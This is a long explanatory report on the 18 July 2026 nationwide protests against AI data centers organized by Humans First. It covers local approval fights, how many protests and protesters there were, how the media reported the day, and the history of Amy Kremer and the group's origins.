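# The Humans First protests against AI data centers on 18 July 2026

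## AI data centers and the local disputes before July 2026

On 18 July 2026 the nonprofit Humans First coordinated 142 protests against AI data centers in 42 US states. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009 against taxes, bailouts and government overreach. The protests took nationwide a fight that towns and counties had been having for several years, usually over a single project and in front of a planning board.

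### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a building full of servers that train or run AI systems, with its own power supply and cooling. Many sites have several such buildings. Data centers have existed for decades, and the earliest US permit that Business Insider could find dates from 1976. AI has mainly changed the size of data centers.

The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW), the amount of electricity a facility can draw at one moment. Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) uses "hyperscale", the term for the largest class of data center, for facilities that use 40 MW or more. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) estimates that 1,000 MW can power about a million US homes, so the smallest hyperscale facility draws roughly as much as 40,000 homes. The newest are many times larger. Meta's Prometheus site began in 2017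 as a conventional data center. The research group Epoch AI expected its power to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026 after Meta converted it for AI, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

Servers turn that electricity into heat, and many sites use water to carry the heat away. Some of the largest use several million gallons a day, according to Business Insider, though newer closed-loop systems recirculate their water and need less. Nearly every site also keeps diesel generators for power cuts. A planned center in Frederick County, Maryland, would have 99 of them, according to *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* (Kubersky, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW.

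Land use was another concern. Amazon's 14-building complex in Ridgeland, Mississippi, would take up nearly 800 acres of woodland. In Box Elder County, Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary proposed a 40,000-acre site. After residents and lawmakers objected, he pledged in June 2026 to cut it roughly in half.

Parcels of that size are hard to find near cities, which helps explain why the rapid construction of AI data centers has moved into farming counties. In February 2026, 87% of operating data centers were in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones were in rural areas, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026). Some 39% of the planned ones were going to counties that had none. Miquel Vila, lead researcher at the tracking project Data Center Watch, told Fortune that officials and residents in these places have little experience with large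 data centers and that hearings there tend to get heated (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*).

### How a project gets approved

A data center project usually starts when a developer buys land or signs agreements to buy it later, often through a shell company whose name doesn't identify the developer. Meta has used one called Wildcat LLC. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, says developers hide their identities this way for as long as they can. Price is presumably one reason, since a farmer who knows the buyer is Meta will ask for more.

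Around the same time, the developer begins talking to local officials. Many technology companies have insisted that these officials sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal the developer's name or plans. An official who signs one may discuss a project with a company for months without being able to tell voters about it. Kubersky reported that Microsoft stopped using NDAs with local governments in March 2026, saying it wanted to build trust.

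The next step is zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. Land zoned for farming or housing generally has to be rezoned before anyone can build a data center on it. The developer applies, a planning or zoning commission holds a hearing and votes, and the elected council or county board, which can overrule the commission, makes the final decision. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly rejected a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later.

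Residents have the best chance to object at the rezoning stage, which is also when they usually first hear of the project. The land deals are private and the NDAs keep officials quiet, so the rezoning application is often the first document a neighbor can read. By then the developer has spent money and may have the support of the officials who will vote. Kaitlyn Gruenbacher, who lives on a third-generation farm in Sedgwick County, Kansas, learned early in 2026 that a developer wanted to build across the road. The developer had bought, or signed agreements to buy, more than 300 acres. Gruenbacher and other residents packed town halls, and in May the county extended its study period on new applications by 90 days.

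Hannah Wiseman, a professor of environmental law at Penn State, told Kubersky that many local governments have no land use rules, so a developer there "can pretty much do whatever they want."

Developers often ask for a tax abatement, a reduction of or exemption from taxes that a government grants to attract a project. When a city or county grants the abatement, residents can speak at the meeting and later vote against the officials who approved it, but the town has nothing to vote on if state law already exempts data centers.

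The developer also needs a contract with an electric utility, which tends to take a long time. A University of Florida analysis of data center construction cites Boston Consulting Group's estimate that a new data center takes two to three years to build, while the grid studies and upgrades it requires usually take four to eight. Developers therefore have good reason to approach the utility well before the public knows about the project. State regulators oversee the prices in proceedings that few residents follow. New substations and power lines are easier to fight because they too need a route and a hearing. In Fairfax County, Virginia, opponents of a $165 million project lost a county board vote in September 2024 and then opposed the substation and transmission lines the project would need.

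After that, what remains is the courts and the ballot.

### How many data centers, and how many disputes

Two counts turn up constantly in coverage of the build-out, and neither measures quite what people take it to measure.

The figure of 1,416 data centers comes from Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026), which maps those that companies had built or had approval to build at the end of 2025. They are in 45 states and Washington, DC. States regulate backup generators through air permits, so the reporters asked every state and Washington, DC, for the permits that data centers had received. The permits listed the facilities' locations and owners. The reporters estimated how much electricity each facility would use from the number and type of its generators.

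The 1,416 therefore include facilities that haven't been built yet and older data centers that have little to do with AI. Meta says it has 28 US data centers, not the 38 on the map, and that some of the extra ones are offices. Equinix says it has 79 built or under construction, while the reporters found permits for 56. The method is least accurate for the giant AI projects that people are most likely to protest against, because some developers now build their own power plants and skip the backup generators. Business Insider acknowledges that sites such as xAI's complex in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana look far smaller in the data than they are.

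Other trackers report very different totals. Cleanview (2026) listed 4,592 data centers on 1,532 campuses in November 2026, but it counts each building separately, and more than half of those listed (2,602) were still planned. Permits are a more useful measure of the pace of growth than any total. States issued permits for 176 new data centers in 2025, the most in any year so far.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth approximately $130 billion, that local opposition "blocked or delayed" between January and March 2026. Retellings have made this claim slightly stronger. Rogelberg's article, for example, describes "more than $130 billion" of projects as "delayed or cancelled".

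Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. Its researchers read local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers May 2024 to March 2025 and defines a project as "blocked" when local authorities permanently refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. A project is "delayed" when opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still pursuing it.

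The project list in that first report gives some reason for caution. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked, and $14 billion of that was a single proposal by the developer Tract in Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the same area three months later. The report lists the Fort Worth campus as "delayed" even though the council had approved its zoning. The report also warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since grid connections, regulation and the market hold projects up too. In Wake County, North Carolina, for example, Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250 MW data center after petitions and protests, but gave a change in the zoning ordinance as the reason.

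Data Center Watch's free summary for the first quarter of 2026 gives only a combined total for blocked and delayed projects, and it sells the project-level data. The $130 billion is therefore best read as the value of projects that met organized opposition. The value of the projects that opponents stopped is unknown and probably much lower.

The dollar figures also vary widely, because a few enormous projects dominate them. In April to June 2025 the group counted 20 disrupted proposals worth $98 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. In the same months of 2026 it counted 45 projects, but they were worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That count was down from 75 in the first quarter, so disruption was not growing steadily before the July protests.

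Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* (2026) also reports a rise in the number of active opposition groups, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in 49 states at the end of March 2026. The second-quarter count was 843, so nearly all of the growth came in the first three months of 2026. At least in its first report, Data Center Watch included groups that fight a power plant or a transmission line that a data center might need. Andy Cvengros, who arranges data center deals at the real estate firm JLL, had noticed the change too. He told Fortune of seven or eight recent deals in which opponents had gone door to door or put signs in people's yards.

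### Festus, Missouri

Festus is a small town near St. Louis. The developer CRG, part of the construction company Clayco, wanted to build a $6 billion data center there, probably a hyperscale one, on 360 acres north of Highway 67. CRG did not say publicly which company would operate it. After months of growing anger, the city council approved a development agreement on 30 March 2026.

Eight days later, the town held its regular council election. Four of the eight seats were up, and all four incumbents lost to candidates who had run against the data center and for more transparency (NPR Illinois, 2026).

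The mayor, Sam Richards, told the radio station KMOX that a "vocal minority" had knocked on a lot of doors, and he was still not convinced that most of the town opposed the project. Four defeats out of four on that one issue is about as clear a signal as a council election can give, though a local election only measures the views of people who vote.

The election came too late to decide the matter because the city had already entered into a contract with the developer, which Richards had signed. Opponents then asked a court to void both the rezoning and the agreement. According to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Festus Voters Oust Four Council Members Over $6 Billion Data Center Deal*, they alleged secret talks with the developer, too little public notice and "spot zoning", which means rezoning one parcel for its owner's benefit against the pattern of the surrounding land. They also started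 recall petitions against officials who had not been on the ballot.

Voters had removed officials over data centers before Festus. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed the council members who had backed an Amazon data center. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, a recall of two port officials in June 2023 did end a project, because the new board could still cancel it. In the spring of 2026, two council members in Independence, Missouri, also lost their seats after supporting a tax break for a data center (Michigan Public, 2026).

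### Port Washington, Wisconsin

On 7 April 2026, the same day as the Festus election, voters in Port Washington, a city on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee, voted on a ballot question. Vantage Data Centers was already building a $15 billion campus there for Oracle and OpenAI. The campus would draw 1,300 MW, about as much power as 1.3 million homes.

The dispute in Port Washington was over how the city had helped pay for the data center. In November 2025 the city approved a tax incremental district worth about $458 million. In such a district, the extra property tax from a new development goes toward the development's costs instead of the general budget. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected more than 1,000 signatures to force a vote on these districts.

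The question certified by the City of Port Washington (2026) asked whether the city should need voters' approval before creating any tax incremental district with a base value or project costs above $10 million. It did not mention data centers. It passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, with turnout near 51%, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026). Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, described it as a possible model for opponents elsewhere. That is a fair description of the campaign, but the ordinance is a check on subsidies, and a data center that asks for no such district can still go ahead without a vote.

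The rule also did not affect the project that had started the dispute, because it applies only to future districts, as Gigafact's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* (2026) explained. In mid-April, a judge was still considering a challenge to the rule from business and trade groups. A separate lawsuit challenged the existing district, arguing that it was in effect "a gift of public tax funds" to a developer that did not need one.

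### From single projects to general halts

Opponents in both towns were reacting to decisions that officials had already made. By the spring of 2026, many activists elsewhere wanted to act before officials decided. They usually demanded a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building data centers. Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states in the first quarter, from members of both parties, and New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in June.

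In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the house of a local councilor who had backed a $500 million project, and a note under the doormat read "no data centers", according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026).

Seattle became the largest US city with a moratorium. According to *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), activists there began holding public discussions in the autumn of 2025, before any company had publicly announced a large data center in the city. The opposition was already organized when news of at least five proposals broke in April 2026.

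## The protests of 18 July 2026 and how they were reported

Humans First announced a "Nationwide Day of Protest" in June 2026, about a month ahead. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* reported that the group had at that point planned rallies in at least 13 places in Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia. After the protests, most news reports put the total at 142 in 42 states.

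That is fast growth, and people very likely protested in most of the country that Saturday. But 142 is the number of events, and Humans First had no national count of the people who came. The crowds that reporters described were small.

### From 13 sites to 142

The number of planned protests kept rising until 18 July. In the days before, the technology site Gadget Review counted 120 protests in 37 states. On the eve, Volcovici and Baertlein (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*, that opponents planned to protest in at least 125 locations. Late on Friday, 17 July, the list included 16 protests in Texas, 11 in Georgia, and seven each in California, Florida and Pennsylvania.

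The final figure comes from Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026), published on the Saturday. Texas had risen to 18 protests and California to eight, while Georgia still had 11. Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana had seven each. Those six states account for 58 of the 142 protests, which leaves 84 for the other 36 states, an average of about 2.3 each. At least 12 of those 36 states had only one or two.

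Reuters did not say where it got the figure of 142, but it very probably came from Humans First, which kept the list of events. The figure continues the earlier counts of planned protests and is close to what Humans First was advertising beforehand. Kat Tenbarge, of the newsletter Spitfire News, wrote that "nearly 150" protests were on the schedule. Chris Barron, who handled press relations for Humans First, told Reuters that counts of protesters were not immediately available, nationally or for single cities. Having a count of events but not of protesters that day is what one would expect if 142 was simply the length of the list.

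Nobody seems to have checked the list independently, which would have meant contacting 142 hosts or finding a photograph or local report for each place. The Reuters article describes four protests. The true number could be lower, because hosts sometimes cancel and parts of the country had dangerous weather that day. It could also be higher if some groups protested without telling Humans First.

The record is thin for most sites, including Wasilla, Alaska. Virginia Heffernan's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, in The New Republic, mentions a protest there in half a sentence, with a link to a page of photographs at Business Insider. The number of protesters is unknown. The local dispute is better documented. In the Matanuska-Susitna Borough, which includes Wasilla, opponents have started a petition, *No Data Centers in Matanuska-Susitna Borough Alaska* (2026),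 against two proposals. One is a plan to market public land for a data center with a company called Terra Energy. The mayor vetoed it, but the borough assembly voted 6–1 in March to override the veto. The other proposal would give a state development agency 19,950 acres, about 31 square miles, for data centers.

### How local groups joined

Humans First put up a website with a countdown clock and a tool for finding the nearest protest, then invited local groups to sign themselves up rather than organizing the 142 protests itself. *Humans First Movement Protests AI Data Centers* (Miller, 2026) described the website a month before the protests. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* found social media posts promoting the protests, but no record that Humans First had paid for the Facebook advertisements that one local organizer remembered seeing.

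The website listed the dangers as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. Almost any group already fighting a data center could find its complaint on the list. Humans First told Axios that it mainly wanted to rally conservatives but that anyone was welcome.

The hosts were a mixed group. Eva Cardona, 31, organized the protest in Tyler, Texas. She had never organized a protest before and described herself to Reuters as a "political nomad". Ivan DelSol, who leans left, helped lead the protest in Imperial County, California, and was angry about how much water a proposed data center there might take from the Colorado River. A group called No Data Centers Hernando County hosted the protest in Spring Hill, Florida.

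A local chapter of Indivisible, a progressive network founded to resist Donald Trump, also held an event on 18 July. The listing, Indivisible's *National Day of Data Center Protests*, advertised sign-making supplies and used the phrase "unchecked and unwanted expansion of AI data centers" from the announcement by Kremer, who has spent much of the past decade campaigning for Trump. It is not clear whether the chapter's event is one of the 142.

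Humans First signed up existing groups, which explains how the number of protests could grow nearly elevenfold in a month without a large staff. Some of the 142 protests would probably have happened anyway, on that day or another. Reuters reported, for instance, that the Atlanta protest was one of several similar actions in July. In such places, Humans First added a shared date, which made press coverage much more likely.

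The hosts didn't have to agree with Humans First about what to do. Kremer told Reuters that she did not support moratoriums like New York's, but the protesters in Spring Hill wanted a permanent ban. They thought that the one-year moratorium the Hernando County commission had unanimously approved in June was too little. The Verge described their protest in *The right-wing boomers protesting data centers*.

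### Kenilworth, New Jersey

The protest in Kenilworth, a borough of about 8,500 people in northern New Jersey, has the fullest record, in large part because it was a short trip from New York City, where many journalists live. At least four writers attended. Tenbarge went because it was the closest protest on the list.

CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, was already building a $1.8 billion data center complex in the borough. The Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, a local group formed to oppose the complex, ran the rally. Renee Spaziani, one of the group's leaders, saw the notice for the national day on Facebook twice before deciding to join because "we need more eyes on Kenilworth." She told Tenbarge that traditional journalists often ignored the group's requests for coverage.

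Before the protest, some progressives emailed Spaziani with concerns about the politics of Humans First. Spaziani, who identifies with neither side, dismissed the concerns, and learned only from a journalist on the day of the protest that Kremer had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

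Smoke from Canadian wildfires had pushed the air quality index to around 170, which the US Environmental Protection Agency classes as unhealthy, and there was a flood watch. Protesters holding signs such as "Water plants, not servers" lined the main road outside the municipal building, and drivers of passing cars, trucks and city buses honked in support. At one o'clock, as heavy rain set in, the protesters marched to the construction site and back. The marchers included a woman in a wheelchair who lives next to the site and depends on bottled oxygen.

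Transformer counted more than 30 protesters and Tenbarge more than 40, while Heffernan wrote of "dozens". People coming and going during the protest would explain the difference, and Tenbarge mentions a "remaining group" by the time of the march.

The writers disagreed more about the protesters' politics. A New York Post writer wearing a jacket from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Heffernan that they looked like "mostly lefties", but Heffernan disagreed. Transformer's reporter asked the protesters and found Democrats, Republicans and people who were fed up with both parties. Alyssa Magnifico, 22, told Tenbarge that she and her friends leaned left, but that Kenilworth was something of a Republican pocket in a Democratic state.

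Magnifico found out about the data center when construction noise started about 200 feet from her house. CoreWeave's site is right on Kenilworth's border with Union, a much larger town where she and many other coalition members live. Many of the people closest to the building therefore cannot vote in Kenilworth. According to Spaziani, council members used this against them, saying that no Kenilworth residents had come to object, although two had spoken at a meeting. The council also said it had informed residents, which Spaziani denied. Another Union resident, Wanda España, who uses Microsoft's AI assistant at work, was sure the project would have failed if the borough had put it to a vote.

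According to Tenbarge, more than 100 members and neighbors had turned up at the same municipal building to argue with the council, at least twice the crowd on the national day of protest. The smoke and rain must explain some of the difference, but a meeting also lets residents address the officials who approved the project in person, which a roadside rally doesn't.

### How many people came

Reporters or organizers gave crowd sizes for five protests in the main accounts of the day:

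| Place | Crowd | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring Hill, Florida | a little under a dozen | The Verge, in *The right-wing boomers protesting data centers* |
| Atlanta, Georgia | about a dozen | a volunteer at the event, to Reuters |
| Tyler, Texas | about a dozen | Reuters, which interviewed the organizer |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | more than 30, or more than 40 | reporters for Transformer and Spitfire News |
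| Imperial County, California | about 50 | an organizer, to Reuters |

Together that is roughly 125 people. The 50 protesters in Imperial County were a respectable crowd given temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. The dozen in Atlanta were few for a metropolitan area of some six million people. Local organizers told Reuters that attendance was lower than they had expected in some rural areas and in major cities such as Atlanta. Barron, speaking for Humans First, was "thrilled with the turnout".

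Atlanta's turnout may have been low because the people with the most reason to protest faced a long drive. The dozen who came had traveled from smaller Georgia towns, where developers are building the largest data centers, and few people in Atlanta live near a hyperscale project. Distance can't be the full explanation, though, because turnout also disappointed organizers in some rural areas.

The five crowds are too small a sample to give a reliable estimate of total attendance at the 142 protests. They average about 25 people, which would put the total at about 3,500. But the total would be about 1,700 if the typical protest was the size of Tyler's, and 7,100 if it was the size of Imperial County's.

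The five sites are also not a random sample. Kenilworth is in the table because it is near New York. Reuters called Atlanta because it is a big city in a state with many projects, and Imperial County because of a fight there over scarce water, so neither is a typical site. Two of the figures come from people who helped run the event.

Crowd sizes at protests also vary widely, and a handful of large rallies can easily account for most of the participants. A single rally of 1,000 people that national reporters missed would add more than a quarter to the 3,500, while each listed event that fell through would lower the total. A total of a few thousand would be consistent with the five crowds, but the evidence is too weak to support an estimate.

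The turnout on 18 July suggests that Humans First had only a modest ability to mobilize people, but it is weaker evidence of how many people object to data centers. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 14% of respondents said they would support a data center in their own community for the AI projects of companies such as Meta or Amazon, and about a third approved of the pace of construction nationwide. Most people who dislike something never protest against it, and those who feel strongly about a particular data center have usually put their effort into hearings and local elections.

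### Was it the first national protest?

Volcovici and Baertlein called the day "the first coordinated national effort" to channel anger at the data center build-out. Other outlets, including Tom's Hardware (*142 AI data center protests staged in 42 states*) and the trade publication Techstrong.it, repeated the claim as fact, while The Next Web's *Data centre backlash goes national as protests hit 42 US states* attributed the word "first" to the organizers.

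Activists had coordinated protests before July, although the clearest case stayed within one state. In April 2026, they planned rallies in six Michigan cities on the same weekend, according to Planet Detroit (2026). They wanted the state to repeal its tax breaks for data centers and impose a one-year moratorium, and they blamed the projects on political donations by two big utilities, DTE Energy and Consumers Energy. FOX 47 News confirmed that rallies went ahead in Lansing and elsewhere. One man at the Lansing rally planned to go on to the Ann Arbor and Detroit rallies, which is another reason to be wary of adding up crowds from several sites.

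There were also national campaigns. Third Act (2026), a group for activists over 60, was running one by April, with monthly calls on how to win a moratorium. On 21 April it held a walking tour in Washington, DC, with several environmental and consumer groups. On 12 June, shortly before the Humans First announcement, Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) presented a national coalition of hundreds of organizations demanding "No New Data Centers!"

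The most serious challenge to the claim comes from a looser movement also called No Data Centers. The newsletter thepeopledissent (2026), which lists upcoming demonstrations, told readers in *Show Up. Speak Out* to look out for this movement's protests on 27 June. It described the movement as grassroots and nonpartisan and said it held protests every other Saturday. On that schedule, the next protests would have fallen on 11 and 25 July, so the Humans First protests on 18 July were not just an existing series under a new label.

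Humans First can fairly claim the first national protest day if those June protests took place in only a few towns, but not if they reached a dozen states. The wording used on the eve of the protests was too strong in either case, because a coalition of hundreds of groups with one demand is also a coordinated national effort. It is safer to say that 18 July was probably the first day on which people protested against data centers in most US states at once.

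### How the media reported the day

Much of the coverage was based on two Reuters articles, one from before the protests and one from after. They share most of their text, including Kremer's comparison with the Tea Party and the June poll. The second adds scenes from the protests, a statement from the industry's lobby group and, several paragraphs down, the remarks about disappointing attendance. An editor who read only its headline and opening would have learned that there were many protests, but not that some were tiny.

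Tom's Hardware put the figure of 142 in its headline. The Next Web used the 42 states in its headline, and its article opened by saying that the opposition had "started behaving like a movement", with utility bills as the underlying grievance. Techstrong was one of the few outlets covering the protests from a distance to mention crowd sizes, reporting that some rallies drew only a dozen people and others several dozen.

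The editors had little choice but to use the site count, since it was the only national figure anyone had. The number of states was a weaker statistic for a headline, because a single protest puts a state on the list. Many writers cited the Reuters/Ipsos poll where an article would normally give a crowd estimate. The poll is much better evidence of what Americans think about data centers than a rally could be, but next to "142 protests" it may give readers the impression of a mass turnout.

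Several outlets also misreported numbers. KSL's *Data center protests go national as backlash grows* ran the Reuters preview under a summary in which protests "occurred in 125 locations", although the article described only plans. Heffernan turned Gadget Review's 120 protests into 120 "construction projects" that the protesters were targeting. Tom's Hardware wrote that more than 70% of Americans "now oppose data centers", but that figure appears to come from a Gallup poll in which about 70% opposed building data centers in their own area.

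Conservative outlets covered the protests. The Daily Signal reprinted the second Reuters article as *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026), keeping its references to the poor attendance and the left-leaning organizer in California. About a week before the protests, the Washington Examiner's *What to know about upcoming national day of protest against data centers* presented them as part of a debate among Republicans, who broadly support data centers but worry about how fast companies are building them and who controls the technology.

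Some other previews paid more attention to Kremer's past. The technology site TechRadar illustrated its article on the June announcement, *US Conservatives organise 'Nationwide Day of Protest'* (Collins, 2026), with a photograph of Trump supporters marching to the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The standfirst called Humans First "a Republican group", though the group calls itself conservative.

Foreign coverage was thinner and emphasized the number of states even more. In Russia, *В США начались массовые протесты против ИИ* (Jin, 2026) announced in its headline that "mass protests against AI" had begun in the United States, and reported that residents of 42 states had come out against data centers. "Mass" is hard to reconcile with a dozen people in Tyler, and "against AI" is broader than many protesters' aims. España, for example, uses AI at work. In Thailand, the news site Post Today (2026)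 also led with the 42 states and stressed the environment and natural resources.

Syria's state news agency, SANA, published a short Spanish-language summary of the Reuters reporting. *Protestas en 42 estados de EEUU* (Saad, 2026) focused on secrecy and on officials who had signed non-disclosure agreements. It included the poll results but no attendance figures.

*美国反数据中心运动蔓延向全国，AI基建热潮遭遇阻力*, by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026), focused more on what the protests meant for investment, under a headline about the AI construction boom meeting resistance. The article, published on Saturday evening US time, stated that protests had taken place in at least 125 locations and gave the state totals from Friday night. It also reported that on the Tuesday of that week New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signed an order imposing a one-year halt on construction of data centers that use 50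 MW or more, which made the opposition look more consequential than any rally did.

The news photographs show little about crowd size, because a picture of a few people holding signs looks much the same whether 10 or 500 people attended. They can also mislead readers about location. Heffernan's article about Kenilworth and The Verge's article about Spring Hill both used photographs by the agency AFP of a third protest, outside a hall in New Port Richey, Florida.

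Journalists who went to a protest wrote quite different articles from those who worked from the Reuters text. They saw that few people had come, but most still thought the day important because of who was there. Heffernan conceded that Kenilworth "wasn't a revolution" but was reminded of both the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, the left-wing protest movement of 2011. Heffernan thought that an alliance of right and left against the technology industry could change American politics. The Verge made a similar point about Spring Hill, where conservatives' complaints about the environment, surveillance and quality of life resembled those of progressives. It also noted a fear more common on the right, that China might infiltrate American technology. Weisberger (2026), in *The newest bipartisan issue*, quoted that passage and drew a lesson for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor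 of Florida who had the support of a pro-AI campaign group and was losing Republican voters over data centers.

Tenbarge was the least comfortable with this alliance. She had reported in March that Trump supporters were quietly running Humans First while it recruited left-wing New Yorkers, and other kinds of critics have since called the group astroturf. But after watching people march through a flood in Kenilworth, she concluded that Humans First might have an edge over politicians who only declare moratoriums.

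## Amy Kremer and the making of Humans First

By July 2026 Amy Kremer had been organizing protests for 17 years, but she had worked on AI for little more than six months. Staff of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the dangers of advanced AI, had started Humans First and wanted someone who could reach conservatives. By the end of April she was running the whole group, and its left-wing members were leaving.

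### From the Tea Party to Trump

Kremer was a Delta Air Lines flight attendant who quit to raise her daughter. She came to politics through Twitter and a blog, where she helped spread the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. In 2009 she helped organize the first Tea Party protests. She was a founding member of Tea Party Patriots, a national group, but left that October for another, the Tea Party Express. Her former colleagues at Tea Party Patriots sued her, alleging that she had tried to keep them from using the group's shared resources.

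A Republican consulting firm in Sacramento set up the Tea Party Express through a political action committee. The group ran national bus tours, with rallies for conservative candidates along the way. Kremer became its chair and one of the best-known figures in the movement. In the summer of 2013 she toured the country to press Republicans in Congress to cut off funding for Obama's health care law. She resigned in April 2014.

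In early 2016 Kremer chaired a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. Super PACs are committees that can raise unlimited money for election spending. The group became Great America PAC, and she left that May, complaining that others had made decisions without her. In June she co-founded Women for Trump and a related super PAC with a goal of raising at least $30 million. By March 2017 that super PAC had raised $26,813. She ran for Congress in Georgia that spring and won 351 votes, or 0.18% of the total.

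Kremer has been much better at drawing crowds than at raising money or winning votes. In 2019 she and her daughter, Kylie Jane Kremer, founded Women for America First, which protested against Trump's impeachment and, in April 2020, against COVID stay-at-home orders. While officials were still counting votes in the 2020 election, the organization started a Facebook group called "Stop the Steal". The group gained 320,000 members in 22 hours, and Facebook soon removed it after members posted death threats and called for civil war.

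### The rally of 6 January 2021

Women for America First held the permit for the rally at the Ellipse, a park beside the White House, that preceded the attack on the Capitol. The permit, which the National Park Service issued on 1 January 2021, listed Kylie Kremer as the person in charge. Transformer reports that Amy Kremer helped obtain it. The group had also run a national bus tour to encourage people to attend the rally.

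On the day, Kremer spoke from the stage. She greeted the crowd with "Hello, deplorables!", according to Magzter's *Stars and Strife*, an extract from a 2021 article in the magazine Mother Jones. She alleged electoral fraud and urged Republicans in Congress to vote to challenge the result. She did not take part in the attack on the Capitol. In a statement her group later published, she condemned the violence and blamed it on a "handful of bad actors".

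The most damaging official finding is the inspector general's conclusion that representatives of Women for America First intentionally hid a plan to march after the rally. They had "repeatedly" told the Park Service that they planned no march, according to McBrien (2023), *Interior Department Inspector General Releases Jan. 6 Report*. Talking Points Memo's *Jan. 6 Rally Organizers Planned March From White House To SCOTUS* cites text messages between Amy Kremer's daughter, Kylie, and Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow. Because the messages were Kylie's, the finding is stronger evidence against the organization than against Amy Kremer personally.

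A House committee subpoenaed Kremer and ten others connected with the group in September 2021, and she cooperated. She still believes Trump won in 2020.

Kremer's opponents in the AI debate often bring up this history. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future, compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. The history also helps Humans First, because few people can accuse Kremer of disloyalty to Trump.

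Kremer has also been Georgia's committeewoman on the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body, since 2024. Each state has three members on the committee. Talcott (2026) treated her campaign as a break with the president in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*. Kremer avoids describing it that way. In a Washington Post profile summarized in Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), she said, "It's really not about President Trump," and blamed lawmakers instead.

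### Joe Allen and the Center for AI Safety

The name Humans First seems to have come from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who spent five years discussing technology on *War Room*, the show hosted by Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. He mainly opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of the human condition. He considers it common among AI industry leaders and especially troubling for Christians, because it puts human invention above God's creation. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First".

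That year Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of CAIS. By his account, they began discussing a new organization in the summer. Allen did not share many AI safety researchers' fear that AI would ruin humanity, but he thought their warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on. He wanted the movement to include both his *War Room* audience and disaffected liberals.

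In January 2026, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a special projects associate at CAIS, incorporated the California organization that became Humans First. CAIS gave it a start-up loan.

CAIS still needed someone to lead the conservative side, and its staff asked around. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Kremer at the start of the year. She had already met Allen in December. Steinhauser told Transformer that it was rare to find one person who could both inspire others to act and handle the media. According to Humans First, Tom Gaitens, now one of its advisers, also helped recruit her.

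### Two coalitions, one group

Humans First went public in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group with one "coalition" on the right and another on the left. Kremer was director of conservative coalitions. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led the left-wing coalition. Allen was a senior fellow.

The group held nine town halls in about the first half of the month, according to Spitfire News, starting with four cities in Florida. There it backed Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would have required a parent's permission for children to open accounts with chatbot companions. The state senate had passed the bill, but the house speaker would not allow a vote. Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

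The New York meeting, in a church on the Upper West Side, had a very different tone. Spitfire News reported more than 50 people there, and NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported close to 75. All three organizers who spoke had a background in left-wing organizing, and some in the audience wore merchandise for New York's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The speakers asked people to support a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 AI and technology companies and their largest investors. Data centers were not the main subject, though some neighbors came because they were worried about electricity prices.

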